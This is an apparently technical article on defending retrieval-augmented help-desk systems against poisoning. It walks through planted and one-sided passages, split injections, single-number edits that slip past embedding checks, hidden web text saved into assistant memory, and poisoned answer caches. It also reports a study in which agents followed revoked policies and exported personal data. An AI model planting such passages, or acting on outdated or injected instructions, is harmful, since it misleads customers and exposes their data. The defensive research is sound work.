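A detector that labels passages one at a time can't find a problem that exists only in their combination. Suppose a customer asks the help desk whether a certain router is reliable, and the system retrieves five accurate reviews, all complaints. If the document store also holds forty favourable reviews, an answer based on those five will mislead the customer. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) examines attacks of this kind and notes that filters that flag unusual passages may miss them, because the passages can be correct and on topic.

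Several passages can also together imply a false claim that none of them makes. One page might say that opened goods count as used, and another that customers cannot return used goods. Together they wrongly imply that customers cannot return an opened router, though neither page mentions routers. The attack in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* relies on weak signals like these, which take effect when the system retrieves them together. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, test whether AI agents will act on malicious instructions split across the text they retrieve.

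Combinations of passages can leak private information too. A staff rota may list who was on duty on Friday, while an incident note records that Friday's engineer received a warning. A user with permission to read both can work out who was warned, even if they retrieve the two documents in separate queries. Xu and colleagues call this mosaic disclosure and describe a remedy that tracks the evidence a user has received across queries.

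### Too many sets to check in advance

The number of ways to choose 5 passages from 1,000 is

1,000! / (5! × 995!) = 8,250,291,250,200,

or about 8.25 trillion. A program that checked a million sets per second would need 95 days to get through them, and each new passage would add another 41 billion. For the help desk's 10,000 passages, the same program would need more than 26,000 years.

Most of those sets will never appear in a prompt, but the questions determine which ones do. Once a customer asks a question, the system has only one set of five to check, which contains ten pairs. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) makes a similar point about reranking, where comparing documents with one another is practical because there are few candidates.

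### RobustRAG: answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which prevents a planted passage from influencing how the model reads the others. The model answers the question from one passage at a time, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. The system then combines the answers.

For questions with a fixed list of possible answers, it takes a majority vote. Suppose that the attacker has planted b of the k retrieved passages, which leaves k − b honest ones. Let v₁ and v₂ be the numbers of honest votes for the most popular answer and the runner-up. The attacker cannot change the result if

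v₁ − v₂ > b,

because b extra votes for the runner-up are not enough to catch the winner. This holds whatever the planted passages say and however much the attacker knows about the system. The table applies the condition to five passages about the return period.

| Planted passages | Honest votes | Lead | Can the attacker change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days: 4 | 4 | No |
| 1 | 30 days: 3; 14 days: 1 | 2 | No |
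| 1 | 30 days: 2; 14 days: 1; don't know: 1 | 1 | Yes, by forcing a tie |
| 2 | 30 days: 3 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 30 days: 2; don't know: 1 | 2 | Yes, by forcing a tie |
| 3 | 30 days: 2 | 2 | Yes, by winning 3 to 2 |

The help desk can't check this condition during a query, because it doesn't know which votes are honest. It can instead check whether the winning answer leads by more than b votes in the full count. If it does, it would still win after losing b of its votes, so it must also have the most votes among the honest passages. The operator still has to assume a value for b.

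Voting works poorly when answers are free text, because "30 days" and "You have 30 days to return it" look like different answers. One version of RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model answer the question from those keywords alone. Another version adds up the model's probabilities for each next word across the passages, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

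Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages, one of them planted. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the keyword version with the small model Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong. Under the two attacks they ran, accuracy was 72%. The difference between 38% and 72% comes from questions that RobustRAG answered correctly under those attacks but might get wrong under a better one. With five planted passages out of ten, they could not prove that any answer would stay correct.

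Isolating passages makes it harder to answer questions that need more than one of them. If one page gives the return period and another says it starts on the delivery date, a model that reads them separately can't work out the last day for a return. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages. RobustRAG can put adjacent passages in small groups, which gives the model more context, but one planted passage can spoil a whole group's answer. Larger groups also let the model join fragments that isolation would have kept apart.

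Later methods combine the evidence differently. Shen and colleagues give priority to highly ranked pages, whereas Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because attackers can manipulate it. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues propose another method with a provable guarantee and say that existing defences become unreliable when the model knows little about the retrieved subject. This is a concern for a help desk, since a language model is unlikely to know the company's return policy from its training.

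### The 2026 RAGuard: removing one passage at a time

Two unrelated systems are called RAGuard. The one from July 2026, by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, first uses a retriever trained to rank false documents lower. Its new idea is a leave-one-out check, which measures how much each passage affected the answer after the model has read them all together.

The model first answers from all k passages. It then answers k more times, each time with a different passage missing. For each passage i, the system calculates

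Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ).

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the original answer and the answer without passage i, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls without passage i. The system removes the passage with the highest score, on the theory that a planted passage changes the answer and increases the model's uncertainty.

With five passages, this takes one pass for the original answer and five for the shortened sets, or six in all. If the system removes only one passage, it needs no seventh pass for the final answer, because the model has already answered without that passage.

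Suppose a planted page leads the model to tell the customer that opened routers cannot be returned. Removing any one of the four legitimate pages leaves the answer nearly unchanged, with a similarity of 0.97 and no fall in uncertainty, so each scores 0.03. Removing the planted page changes the answer to "Yes, within 30 days". If the similarity is then 0.40 and uncertainty falls by 0.20, the planted page scores (1 − 0.40) + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.70, and the system discards it.

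The first part of the score can't distinguish a harmful passage from a useful one, since removing the only correct page also changes the answer. Only the uncertainty term points towards a planted passage, and it carries half the weight. Kumar and colleagues had not finished testing the two parts separately. They also describe the final step inconsistently, saying in one place that the system removes the top-scoring passage and in another that it does so only if the score exceeds a threshold. Without a threshold, the system would discard a passage for every question, even when nobody had attacked it.

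The check stopped every attack in tests on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, but few attacks succeeded even without it. The table shows the two settings in which the check was tested. The counts of successful attacks are calculated from the published rates.

| Poisoned share of the data | Retriever | Questions that retrieved a planted passage | Successful attacks without the check | With the check |
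|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary | 69 | 7 | 0 |
| 10% | Specially trained | 69 | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | Ordinary | 190 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | Specially trained | 190 | 13 | 0 |

In the last row, the share of questions with the correct document in the top five also fell from 31.8% to 27.4%. The check prevented 13 successful attacks but pushed the correct document out of the top five for a net 44 questions. It caused no measurable loss with the ordinary retriever.

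These tests placed at most one planted passage among the five. If two passages make the same false claim, removing either one leaves the other to support it, so neither stands out. Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the check after each removal, but have not measured whether this works. Removing two of five passages this way would take up to ten passes. The repeated check might still fail, because the first round could remove a genuine passage instead of a planted one.

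### The poison fraction and the 2025 RAGuard

Both methods struggle when planted passages dominate the retrieved set. The poison fraction is b/k, where b is the number of planted passages among the k retrieved. If the system retrieves five passages and all are planted, the fraction is 100%. If it retrieves 15 and only those five are planted, the fraction falls to 33%.

That fall is useful only if the extra passages help to answer the question. Suppose the store contains g good passages that answer it, and they rank just below the planted ones. In a pool of N passages, the planted share of those that give any answer is

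b / (b + min(g, N − b)).

The table shows this share for five planted passages.

| Good passages in the store | Pool of 5 | Pool of 10 | Pool of 15 | Pool of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 25 | 100% | 50% | 33% | 17% |

Enlarging the pool of retrieved passages can help, but once it includes all the good ones, enlarging it further adds only irrelevant text. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which removes passages far from the consensus of the retrieved set, reports that attack success on Natural Questions fell from 5% to 1% when the system retrieved 16 passages instead of 8. But accuracy dropped sharply as the planted passages approached a majority, falling to 31% when there were five.

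The RAGuard in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, October 2025) retrieves an enlarged pool of 15 passages, filters them and gives the model the five highest-ranked passages that remain. It splits each passage in two and measures the perplexity of each half. It removes a passage if the two perplexities differ unusually, if either is unusually high, or if the passage is suspiciously similar to the question. It judges what is unusual by comparing the scores with those of 1,000 random texts from the store.

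The table gives the results against the PoisonedRAG attack, with five planted texts per question. Besides Natural Questions, the tests used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text, and MS-MARCO, a large set of web search questions.

| Question set | Planted texts caught | Planted texts missed | Good texts flagged | Good texts flagged without an attack | Questions answered correctly |
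|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96.2% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 99.9% |
| HotpotQA | 94.1% | 5.9% | 9.9% | 6.3% | 98.8% |
| MS-MARCO | 92.4% | 7.6% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 97.3% |

Cheng and colleagues call the first of these rates "detection accuracy" and define it as the share of all texts classified correctly. But almost all their figures equal 100% minus the share of planted texts missed, so they are measuring recall instead.

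The last column is harder to accept. Without an attack, their system answered every Natural Questions query correctly, while Zou and colleagues' system answered 70% correctly on what should be the same 100 questions. The two systems used different language models, but that may not fully explain such a large difference.

The description of the similarity filter also doesn't match its results. As described, it flags any passage more similar to the question than 97.5% of the random texts. Retrieval selects the most similar passages from a store of 2.7 million, so the filter should flag nearly all 15. But when Cheng and colleagues used it alone, it flagged only 4.7% of the good texts in Natural Questions. They must have set the threshold in some other way, and an operator would need to know how before copying the method.

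The paper includes a mathematical guarantee, but it is too weak to be useful. With five passages, the lower bound on accuracy is at most about 3%. The guarantee also assumes that planted texts are no more common in the retrieved pool than in the whole store, although attackers write them to be retrieved.

Accuracy began to fall when the attacker planted more than seven texts per question, even though the filters still caught about the same share. Cheng and colleagues found that most questions had no more than five relevant good texts, too few to replace the ones the filters removed.

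### Agreement as evidence

The 2025 RAGuard enlarges the pool but still judges each passage separately. Other systems compare the passages directly, but they differ on whether agreement counts for or against a passage. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes suspicious groups of similar passages, as CleanBase does, but only from the retrieved set. GRADA, as *Factual Yet One-Sided* describes it, instead favours passages with many close neighbours and demotes isolated ones.

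GRADA's rule favours a false refund policy if an attacker plants four versions of it beside one honest page. GuardRAG's rule may remove honest passages, such as four editions of a manual stored with one false page. *GuardRAG* acknowledges this risk and says that its method is also less reliable when the system retrieves only a few planted passages, because they form no clear group.

### Four cases at the help desk

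The following table shows how the three main methods would probably handle four cases, based on their published rules rather than measured results.

| Retrieved passages | RobustRAG | 2026 RAGuard | 2025 RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest page has the answer | Uses it | May remove it | Usually keeps it |
| Honest pages disagree | Follows the majority or passes on both answers | May remove one side | Usually keeps both sides |
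| One false page and four honest ones | Outvotes the false page | Removes the false page if it changed the answer enough | Removes it only if its wording is unusual |
| One false page and nothing else relevant | Gives the false answer | May remove the false page | Usually keeps the false page |

There may be only one page that answers a question about an old router. With RobustRAG, the other four passages produce "I don't know", and the system uses the one real answer. The default keyword version requires a keyword to appear in fewer answers when few passages give one, so the right keywords are kept. The 2026 RAGuard may discard the page because the answer depends on it, a failure that Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. The 2025 RAGuard should keep the page unless its wording is unusual, as it might be if a paragraph of prose is followed by a table of settings.

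Genuine pages may conflict because the company changed the return period from 14 to 30 days and kept both announcements. A useful answer would mention the change and its date. If two pages support each period, RobustRAG's keyword version may give the model "14 days" and "30 days" without the pages that explain the difference. The 2026 RAGuard may remove a page because the model is more certain without it, even though the uncertainty was justified. The 2025 RAGuard doesn't compare claims, so it would probably pass both announcements, with their dates, to the model.

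A single false page is easiest to deal with when four honest pages contradict it. RobustRAG's vote is then 4 to 1, and the lead of four among the honest pages satisfies its guarantee. The 2026 RAGuard works less well if the false page only changes 30 days to 14, because the two answers are otherwise identical and may be too similar for the page to stand out. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example, a date that is wrong by one year. The 2025 RAGuard may miss a fluent false page, but the honest pages that remain may still lead the model to the right answer.

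If the false page is the only one that answers the question, RobustRAG repeats its claim. The 2026 RAGuard may remove the page, but it may also remove an honest page that is the only one with an answer, because in both cases one passage determines the answer and no other passage supports or contradicts it. Comparing passages can't distinguish the false page from the honest one, so the system has to rely on other evidence, such as the source rating.

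### What the system can compute in advance

The system can't prepare RobustRAG's separate answers or the leave-one-out answers before it receives a question, so it must generate answers repeatedly while the customer waits. The 2025 RAGuard can do most of its work at upload, because the perplexity of each half of a passage does not depend on the question. At query time, it needs only the stored scores and each passage's similarity to the question, which retrieval already calculates.

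Comparing pairs of passages in advance is also practical. The help desk's 10,000 passages form about 50 million pairs, and the system can reduce the work by storing only each passage's ten nearest neighbours, as CleanBase does. It can then use these links to label clusters of near-duplicates. It can also store contradictions between pages, as Li and Chen's system does, and look them up whenever both pages appear in the same set.

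Near-duplicate clusters would be particularly useful for voting. Suppose three planted passages are rewordings of one false policy, while two independently written pages give the correct one. The false policy wins an ordinary vote 3 to 2. If each cluster gets only one vote, the correct policy wins 2 to 1. Exact fingerprints would miss the rewordings. When Cheng and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, the system answered 13.2% of the attacked Natural Questions queries correctly.

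Giving each cluster one vote is less drastic than deleting it, because several editions of a legitimate manual would still contribute an answer. But they would have less influence than if each edition had its own vote, and an attacker could avoid clustering by writing more varied texts. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor the CleanBase researchers tested this combination, so the help desk should test it on its own documents before relying on it.

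## Keeping stored results valid when documents or detectors change

A stored verdict describes a document as it was when the system checked it. By the time the system uses that verdict, possibly months later, someone may have edited the document, upgraded the parser or trained a better detector. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which a program checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed. The gap between check and use is short when the check runs during a query, but with offline screening it lasts until the last time anyone retrieves the document.

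### What to store with a verdict

A verdict filed under a document's name or address stays in place when the text changes. It is safer to file it under a hash, the kind of fingerprint that exact-duplicate removal uses, because any edit changes it. With SHA-256, a common hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two texts with the same hash. The full record would be

verdict = V(H(passage), H(file), parser version, detector version, policy version, time),

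where H is the hash function. The passage hash should cover the exact text that the language model will receive. The file needs its own hash because some findings, such as hidden text, concern parts of the file that never reach a passage.

Each stored result should include the parser version, because a new parser may extract different words from the same file. It should also include the version of the detector's model and settings, since a score of 0.6 from one version may not mean the same as 0.6 from the next. The record also needs the policy, which is the set of rules that turns scores into decisions, such as quarantining anything above 0.8. With the time of each verdict, reviewers can find those made before a problem was discovered, such as the theft of a staff account whose pages the system had trusted.

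### The lookup at query time

When the system retrieves a passage, it hashes the text, which takes microseconds, and looks for a verdict with the same hash and the current versions. If it finds none, what it should do next depends on whether the hash or a version differs.

| Result of the lookup | Response at the help desk |
|---|---|
| Everything matches | Use the stored verdict |
| The passage hash differs | Check the new text, or leave it out if the check would take too long |
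| The parser version differs | Extract the text again, and keep the detector's score if the passage hash is unchanged |
| Only the detector version differs | Recheck customers' tickets before use; accept the old verdict on official manuals until the next rescan |
| Only the policy version differs | Apply the new rule to the stored score |
| The verdict is older than a set limit | Confirm that the source is still trusted and the page still current |
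| There is no verdict | Treat the text as live content |

The system must then build the prompt from the same copy of the text that it hashed. If it fetches the passage again, someone could have changed the text since the hash was computed.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies short gaps of this kind in AI agents. For example, an agent might read a calendar and later add a meeting, assuming the time is still free. The paper's test, TOCTOU-Bench, uses 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong labelled the tasks by hand and found a possible gap in 56 of them.

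They then tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls recognised 25% of the vulnerable sequences supplied with the tasks and 14% of those the agent planned itself. The third defence, joining two calls into one operation, worked better. With all three in place, the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks.

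These percentages are of little use for judging document retrieval, because they measure how often a gap existed and how long it lasted, and no attacker tried to exploit one. The gaps also lasted seconds, whereas a stored verdict may be months old. Detection should be easier in a RAG system, which can compare two hashes, than it was for the monitor, which had to use tool descriptions to judge which calls depended on each other. The idea of joining the check to the use still applies, and it is the reason for hashing the same copy of the passage that goes into the prompt.

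### An approved page that someone edits

Suppose the help desk's detector approves a wiki page at 9 a.m. on Monday that says, "Customers can return opened routers within 30 days." At 2 p.m., someone with a stolen staff account changes 30 to 14, and the system indexes the page again. Five minutes later, a customer asks about returns.

If the system stored the verdict under the page's address, the new text inherits the old approval and the customer gets the wrong answer. Storing the verdict under a hash of the text prevents this, because the new text then has no verdict and the system has to check it or leave it out.

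If the index has not yet picked up the edit, it still holds the morning's text. The hash matches, and the customer is correctly told "30 days". But if the company had really changed its policy, the hash would still match and the customer would get an outdated answer. A matching hash proves only that the detector approved this text. To check that the text is current, the system has to compare it with the original page or receive a notice when the original changes.

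*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that even without an attacker, outdated documents can lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise have got right. When the dates were reliable, ranking passages by date and by signs that a newer document had replaced them, as well as by relevance, consistently reduced the problem. *ContextNest* (2026) warns against indexing a document store's whole version history, because a search may then return replaced versions alongside current ones.

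Even an immediate recheck may not protect the customer in the first case, because nothing in the wording of the edited sentence reveals the problem. The system can tell from the hash that something changed, but it still needs a check that can recognise what changed.

### Edits to a single number

Rechecking a page only when its old and new embeddings differ noticeably can miss changed numbers. In *RAGShield* (unrelated to ShieldRAG and TriShieldRAG), Patil (2026) changed single figures in passages about US taxes and benefits. In one case, raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

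Mohanty and colleagues summarise the result as a similarity above 0.999, but Patil's figures vary more than that. Over 174 pairs of passages, the average was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. For 100 pairs from real publications of the IRS, the US tax authority, the average was 0.9996 and the minimum was 0.9974. The conclusion still holds, because an alarm triggered by similarity below 0.95 would have caught none of the 174 edits. With a threshold of 0.98, it would have caught one using the first model and three using the second.

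The size of the change made no difference either. Edits of less than 1% and edits of more than 100% both gave an average similarity of 0.9989 with the first model. Patil's explanation starts from the fact that many models build a text's embedding by averaging the vectors of its n tokens (words or parts of words). If an edit changes t of them, then

‖η(d′) − η(d)‖ ≤ (t/n) × B,

where η(d) and η(d′) are the embeddings before and after the edit, and B is the most that any one token's vector can change. In a passage of 200 tokens, replacing one moves the average by at most B/200. B depends on how the model represents the tokens "30" and "14", and has nothing to do with the difference of 16 between them. The proof treats the other tokens' vectors as fixed, which is not strictly true, because modern models adjust each token's vector to its neighbours. The measurements are therefore better evidence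 than the proof.

A document's hash changes with every edit, even a spelling correction. To find the edits that matter, Patil's system extracts each figure as a claim made up of a subject, a qualifier, a value and a unit. It compares the claim with the same claim from other sources and checks any change against a calendar. For instance, IRS figures normally change once a year, so a new value in June is suspicious.

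RAGShield caught all 430 false figures that Patil made from the IRS publications, in large part because Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two places and built the register of correct values from the same publications. The false-alarm test used 100 Wikipedia passages in which the extractor found no figures to check, so it does not show how often RAGShield raises false alarms on genuine documents full of numbers. When Patil adapted the attacks to the extractor, 43 of 139 went undetected, all because the figure was written in a form the extractor did not recognise.

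If the help desk has only one page on returns, the system can still compare that page with its previous version. The old claim would be (return period, opened router, 30, days), and the new one would have 14 in place of 30. The system could hold back any edit that changes a price, a deadline or a safety limit until the department that owns the policy confirms it, and let spelling corrections through after an ordinary recheck. It could also ask the department to confirm an edit that changes the hash and leaves the extractor unable to find the old figure.

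### Screening and freshness

Every recheck delays when a new version becomes searchable. *PULSAR* (Constable, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured that delay in a search system at Mubadala Investment Company, whose documents can change hourly as a deal nears completion. The system holds about 2.4 million pages. It hashes each file and skips unchanged files. In a changed file, it hashes an image of every page and processes only the pages that differ.

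Over one week, the system handled 50,368 changed pages. The median time from a change to a searchable page was 2.0 seconds, and 95% of changes were searchable within 43 seconds. In the busiest hour, with 5,491 changed pages, the 95th percentile rose to 63 seconds and the slowest change took 328 seconds.

None of these times includes a safety check. A detector that took one second per page and checked one page at a time could check 3,600 pages in the busiest hour, leaving a backlog of 1,891, or more than half an hour's work. Two copies of the detector would keep up. The median page would still take at least three seconds instead of two, which few people would notice. Updates would fall behind mainly during bursts of changes, so the operator has to plan for the busiest hour.

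While a changed page waits to be checked, the system can use the old version, hide the page or use the new version unchecked. PULSAR hides all of a document's pages until it has stored every changed one, and then marks the document as complete. An operator could make that mark depend on the safety checks too. Hiding a page makes sense when a manual's stated maximum pressure has just changed, because the old figure could lead to an injury. For most other edits at the help desk, the system could briefly use the old version, since its verdict is still valid. PULSAR also processes urgent uploads before routine updates, and the help desk could similarly screen changes to official policies before changes to old tickets.

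Page hashes work well for PDFs because their page breaks are fairly stable. Splitting text into pieces of equal length is less convenient, since a sentence added near the top can shift every later boundary and change every later hash. Splitting at headings limits rechecks to the edited section.

### Revoked permissions and replaced policies

A stored verdict should not include permissions, because they can change even when the document stays the same. For example, a payroll officer who moves to another department loses the right to read salary files. The system therefore has to look up the current access list for every query.

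Recording a withdrawal does not guarantee that the system will act on it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems that store long-term memories for AI agents. They gave each system an old policy that allowed a harmful action, such as exporting personal data to outside companies, and a new policy that banned it. They then asked an ordinary question and let one of nine language models choose what to do.

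No system enforced the withdrawal in every case. Mem0 withheld policies that already carried an expiry date, but it left the old policy in force when it had to infer from ordinary text that a new one had replaced it. Zep marked some old policies as invalid in its own records but did not pass the mark to the application. Graphiti passed the mark on but still returned the old policy. In the two systems that returned both policies, the old one always ranked above the new one, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

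The rates come from memory records about company rules, so they do not apply to access lists in a document store, but the same three failures could plausibly occur there. An operator can test for them by withdrawing a test user's access to a harmless file and then searching for it as that user.

### Deleted documents in answer caches

To save time and money, many systems keep an answer cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them for similar questions. Mohanty and colleagues note that a poisoned answer can stay in the cache after the document it came from is deleted. The help desk could delete a planted ticket on Monday and still give out its false telephone number on Friday. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) notes that a cached answer can fit the question perfectly and still be out of date, so checking that two questions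 are similar does not prevent this.

Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, stores each answer with the hashes and versions of the passages behind it. When a similar question arrives, the system retrieves passages again and reuses the answer only if four conditions hold:

1. The new question is close enough to the old one.
2. The new passages overlap enough with the old ones.
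3. The passages that both sets share have the same version.
4. At least 60% of the important words in the cached answer appear in the new passages.

Shah tested this by changing numbers in the source documents and repeating earlier questions. An ordinary cache gave wrong answers to 35% of queries on HotpotQA and 51.5% on mtRAG, a set of longer conversations. With all four conditions, the rates were 0% and 1.5%. The edits did not cause all of the ordinary cache's errors, since it also gave wrong answers to 15.5% of HotpotQA queries when the questions were exact repeats and the documents had not changed.

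The improvement came largely from using the cache much less. On the edited mtRAG documents, the system reused an answer for only 4 of 200 queries, and 3 of those 4 answers were wrong. Even for exact repeats on HotpotQA, it reused answers for about 4% of queries, compared with 41% for the ordinary cache. An operator who installed the cache to save money would therefore save much less.

Shah found that the fourth condition accounted for nearly all of the effect, and that removing either the second or the third made almost no difference. A help desk should still keep both. Suppose the cached answer is "Customers can return opened routers within 30 days" and the page now says 14. The word check ignores anything shorter than three characters, including "30" and "14". Every other word matches, so the outdated answer gets a perfect score.

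A stricter rule would discard a cached answer as soon as any passage behind it changes or disappears. If the system records which answers each passage contributed to, deleting a document can delete those answers at the same time. The deletion should also remove the document's vectors, saved search results and old versions. Only the hash of a rejected text is worth keeping, so that the system can detect the text if the next synchronisation brings it back.

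### Rescanning after a detector update

A new detector may recognise attacks that the old one approved, so an update puts every earlier approval in doubt. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) deals with a similar problem in checking files against a blocklist. The sender's file goes through a full check, and each recipient then runs a much lighter one to confirm that the same file passed. Changes to the blocklist occasionally require extra work, but the lighter checks generally save more work than this adds. Versioned verdicts in a RAG system involve the same trade-off. Looking up a verdict takes little work while the detector stays the same, but an update requires another full scan.

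The help desk can switch detectors before it finishes the rescan. It can start with the passages that customers retrieve most often, those from sources with low ratings, and those whose old scores were just below the threshold. A passage that nobody has retrieved for a year can wait, because the lookup will show that its score came from the old detector version if someone does retrieve it.

Before switching to a new detector, the operator should run both the old and new ones on a sample and review the verdicts that differ. If the new detector wrongly flags one more passage in every hundred, a full rescan of 10,000 passages would quarantine about 100 more good ones at once. The operator must also keep the original files, because a better check for hidden text doesn't help with text that an old parser has already extracted.

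### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Some bad text will get past every check, and the first sign of it may be a user's complaint. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present RAGForensics in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves the top five passages for the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to lead the reader to that answer. It sets aside the passages that are, retrieves replacements, and stops when it has five that are not.

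Zhang and colleagues tested this on three question sets with three attacks, collecting 50 successful attacks for each combination. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the good ones. When they changed the planted texts to mislead the language model that judged them, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% and wrongly flagged at most 4.3%.

The method can also show that planted text did not cause a wrong answer. The system removes the suspect passages and runs the query again. If the answer stays the same, the language model probably made the mistake on its own.

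All the reports in the main tests were genuine, but a help desk can't assume its reports will be. RAGForensics tells the language model to ignore whether a passage is true, so it finds whatever text supports the reported answer. It will flag a legitimate but outdated page if a customer reports an answer based on last year's return policy, and accurate pages if an attacker reports a correct answer as wrong. Staff should therefore confirm the error before removing anything.

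Somebody also has to notice the error. A customer wrongly told that a router can't be returned may keep it. Zhang and colleagues add that the method can't trace attacks meant to produce random wrong answers rather than a specific one.

RAGForensics searches only the current knowledge base, so it will miss a ticket that its author has since edited or deleted. To make such tickets traceable, the help desk can log the hashes of the passages used for each answer and keep old versions outside the search index. Once staff have found the ticket, they can use its source record to find everything else from the same account, and the log to find which other customers received an answer based on the ticket.

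### Live text saved to an assistant's memory

Some assistants save facts and preferences for later sessions. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a separate program extracted all the text from a web page for a travel assistant, which could not tell the hidden text from the visible text. The assistant saved the hidden text as a trusted fact and later recommended the attacker's fake travel company. This was a single demonstration with no reported success rate, but it shows how an attack can continue after the session in which the assistant read the page.

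Text that an assistant saves from a fetched page needs the same checks as an uploaded document before it goes into memory, because the system can later retrieve it for any question. The system may have already checked the page when fetching it, but only against the question asked at the time. A page that looked harmless for a question about flight times could do harm when the user later asks whom to pay. Forcepoint recommends giving each memory a risk score before saving it. The system can then reject or quarantine a risky memory, ask the user to confirm it, or mark it as untrusted.

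When an assistant saves a memory from a web page, the system should check the original page as well as the memory. The assistant often saves a summary in its own words, such as "The emergency booking line is run by this company". This summary contains no hidden text or suspicious command, and its hash matches nothing the system has seen before, so checking it alone would miss some of the evidence on the page. The system should also store the memory with the page's address, hash and source rating. If staff later find that the page was malicious, they can use that record to delete every memory that came from it.

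## What each stage costs in money and delay

Checking a passage once and storing the result saves money only if queries retrieve the passage often enough before it changes. If the check depends only on the document, an operator can estimate in advance whether that will happen.

### When offline screening is cheaper

Suppose a knowledge base has N passages and a share r of them changes each day. The system answers Q queries a day with k passages each, and one check costs c. After t days, the totals are

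offline cost = Nc + rNct and runtime cost = Qkct.

Offline screening starts with a full scan and then checks only the passages that changed. Runtime screening without stored verdicts checks every retrieved passage, even one that it checked a minute earlier for somebody else. The two totals are equal after

t = N / (Qk − rN) days.

The price c cancels out, so a cheaper detector lowers both costs but doesn't change the break-even date. If more passages change each day than the system retrieves, offline screening never becomes cheaper than screening at query time.

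The illustrative cases below all use c = $0.0002. In the first, 2% of a million passages change each day, and the system answers 20,000 queries with eight passages each.

| Case | Passages | Changed per day | Retrieved per day | Offline cost | Runtime cost | Offline cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy service | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 | $200, then $4 a day | $32 a day | 7.1 days |
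| Help desk | 10,000 | 100 | 2,500 | $2, then $0.02 a day | $0.50 a day | 4.2 days |
| Archive that never changes | 10,000,000 | 0 | 1,600 | $2,000 | $0.32 a day | 17 years |
| Archive with 0.1% daily change | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,600 | $2,000, then $2 a day | $0.32 a day | Never |

Over its first year, the busy service would pay $1,660 for offline screening and $11,680 for runtime screening. For the price of runtime screening, it could use an offline detector seven times as expensive. At the help desk, both costs are so small that the choice should depend on delay and accuracy.

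Detector updates weaken the case for offline screening, because each full rescan costs another Nc. If the busy service rescanned everything monthly, its first-year bill would rise to $3,860, still far below the cost of runtime screening. If it rescanned more than once every 7.1 days, offline screening would cost more than runtime screening.

Screening documents at upload doesn't remove the cost of checks that need the user's question. If the busy service also runs a query-dependent detector at the same price per passage, that detector still costs $32 a day. Moving the document check offline reduces the combined bill from $64 a day to $36. But if a single runtime detector already does both jobs, offline screening adds $4 a day and saves nothing. Its advantage is then that it can use information the runtime detector never receives, such as which words were hidden on the page.

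### The same calculation in ordinary retrieval

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Scan or Index?*, use the same kind of formula to decide whether a search index is worth building. With the letters changed to avoid a clash, the cost of answering n queries about a document is

C(n) = P + nq,

where P is the cost of preparing the document and q is the cost of each query. They measured both for eight complete textbooks, counting only the fees charged by outside services.

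An embedding index cost about 1.3 cents per book to prepare and almost nothing per query. In the main alternative, a hosted model called Jev chose the best five passages from up to 50 candidates, which cost at least 0.25 cents per query. The index was cheaper by the sixth query on a book. For 1,000 queries on a book, the index would cost 1.4 cents and having Jev choose passages would cost at least $2.52. Having Jev read the entire book for each one would cost at least $64.43.

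The index was the cheapest method, but it returned 81.3% of the reference evidence in its top five passages, compared with 94.1% when Jev chose from the candidates. Reading the whole book returned 88.7%, less than choosing from the candidates, partly because some scans failed and partly because the later selection rounds discarded useful passages. It also took a median of 25 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for choosing from the candidates.

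Terven and colleagues did not test security, so these percentages do not measure how many attacks either approach would catch. The costs they report do support a common way of screening, where work done in advance narrows the set of documents and an expensive query-time step examines only those that remain.

### Screening a passage at its first retrieval

An operator can also wait to check a passage until a query first retrieves it, then store the verdict for later queries. The operator then pays only for passages that are retrieved, and only once for each version of a passage. If every check has the same price, this costs no more than either offline or runtime screening.

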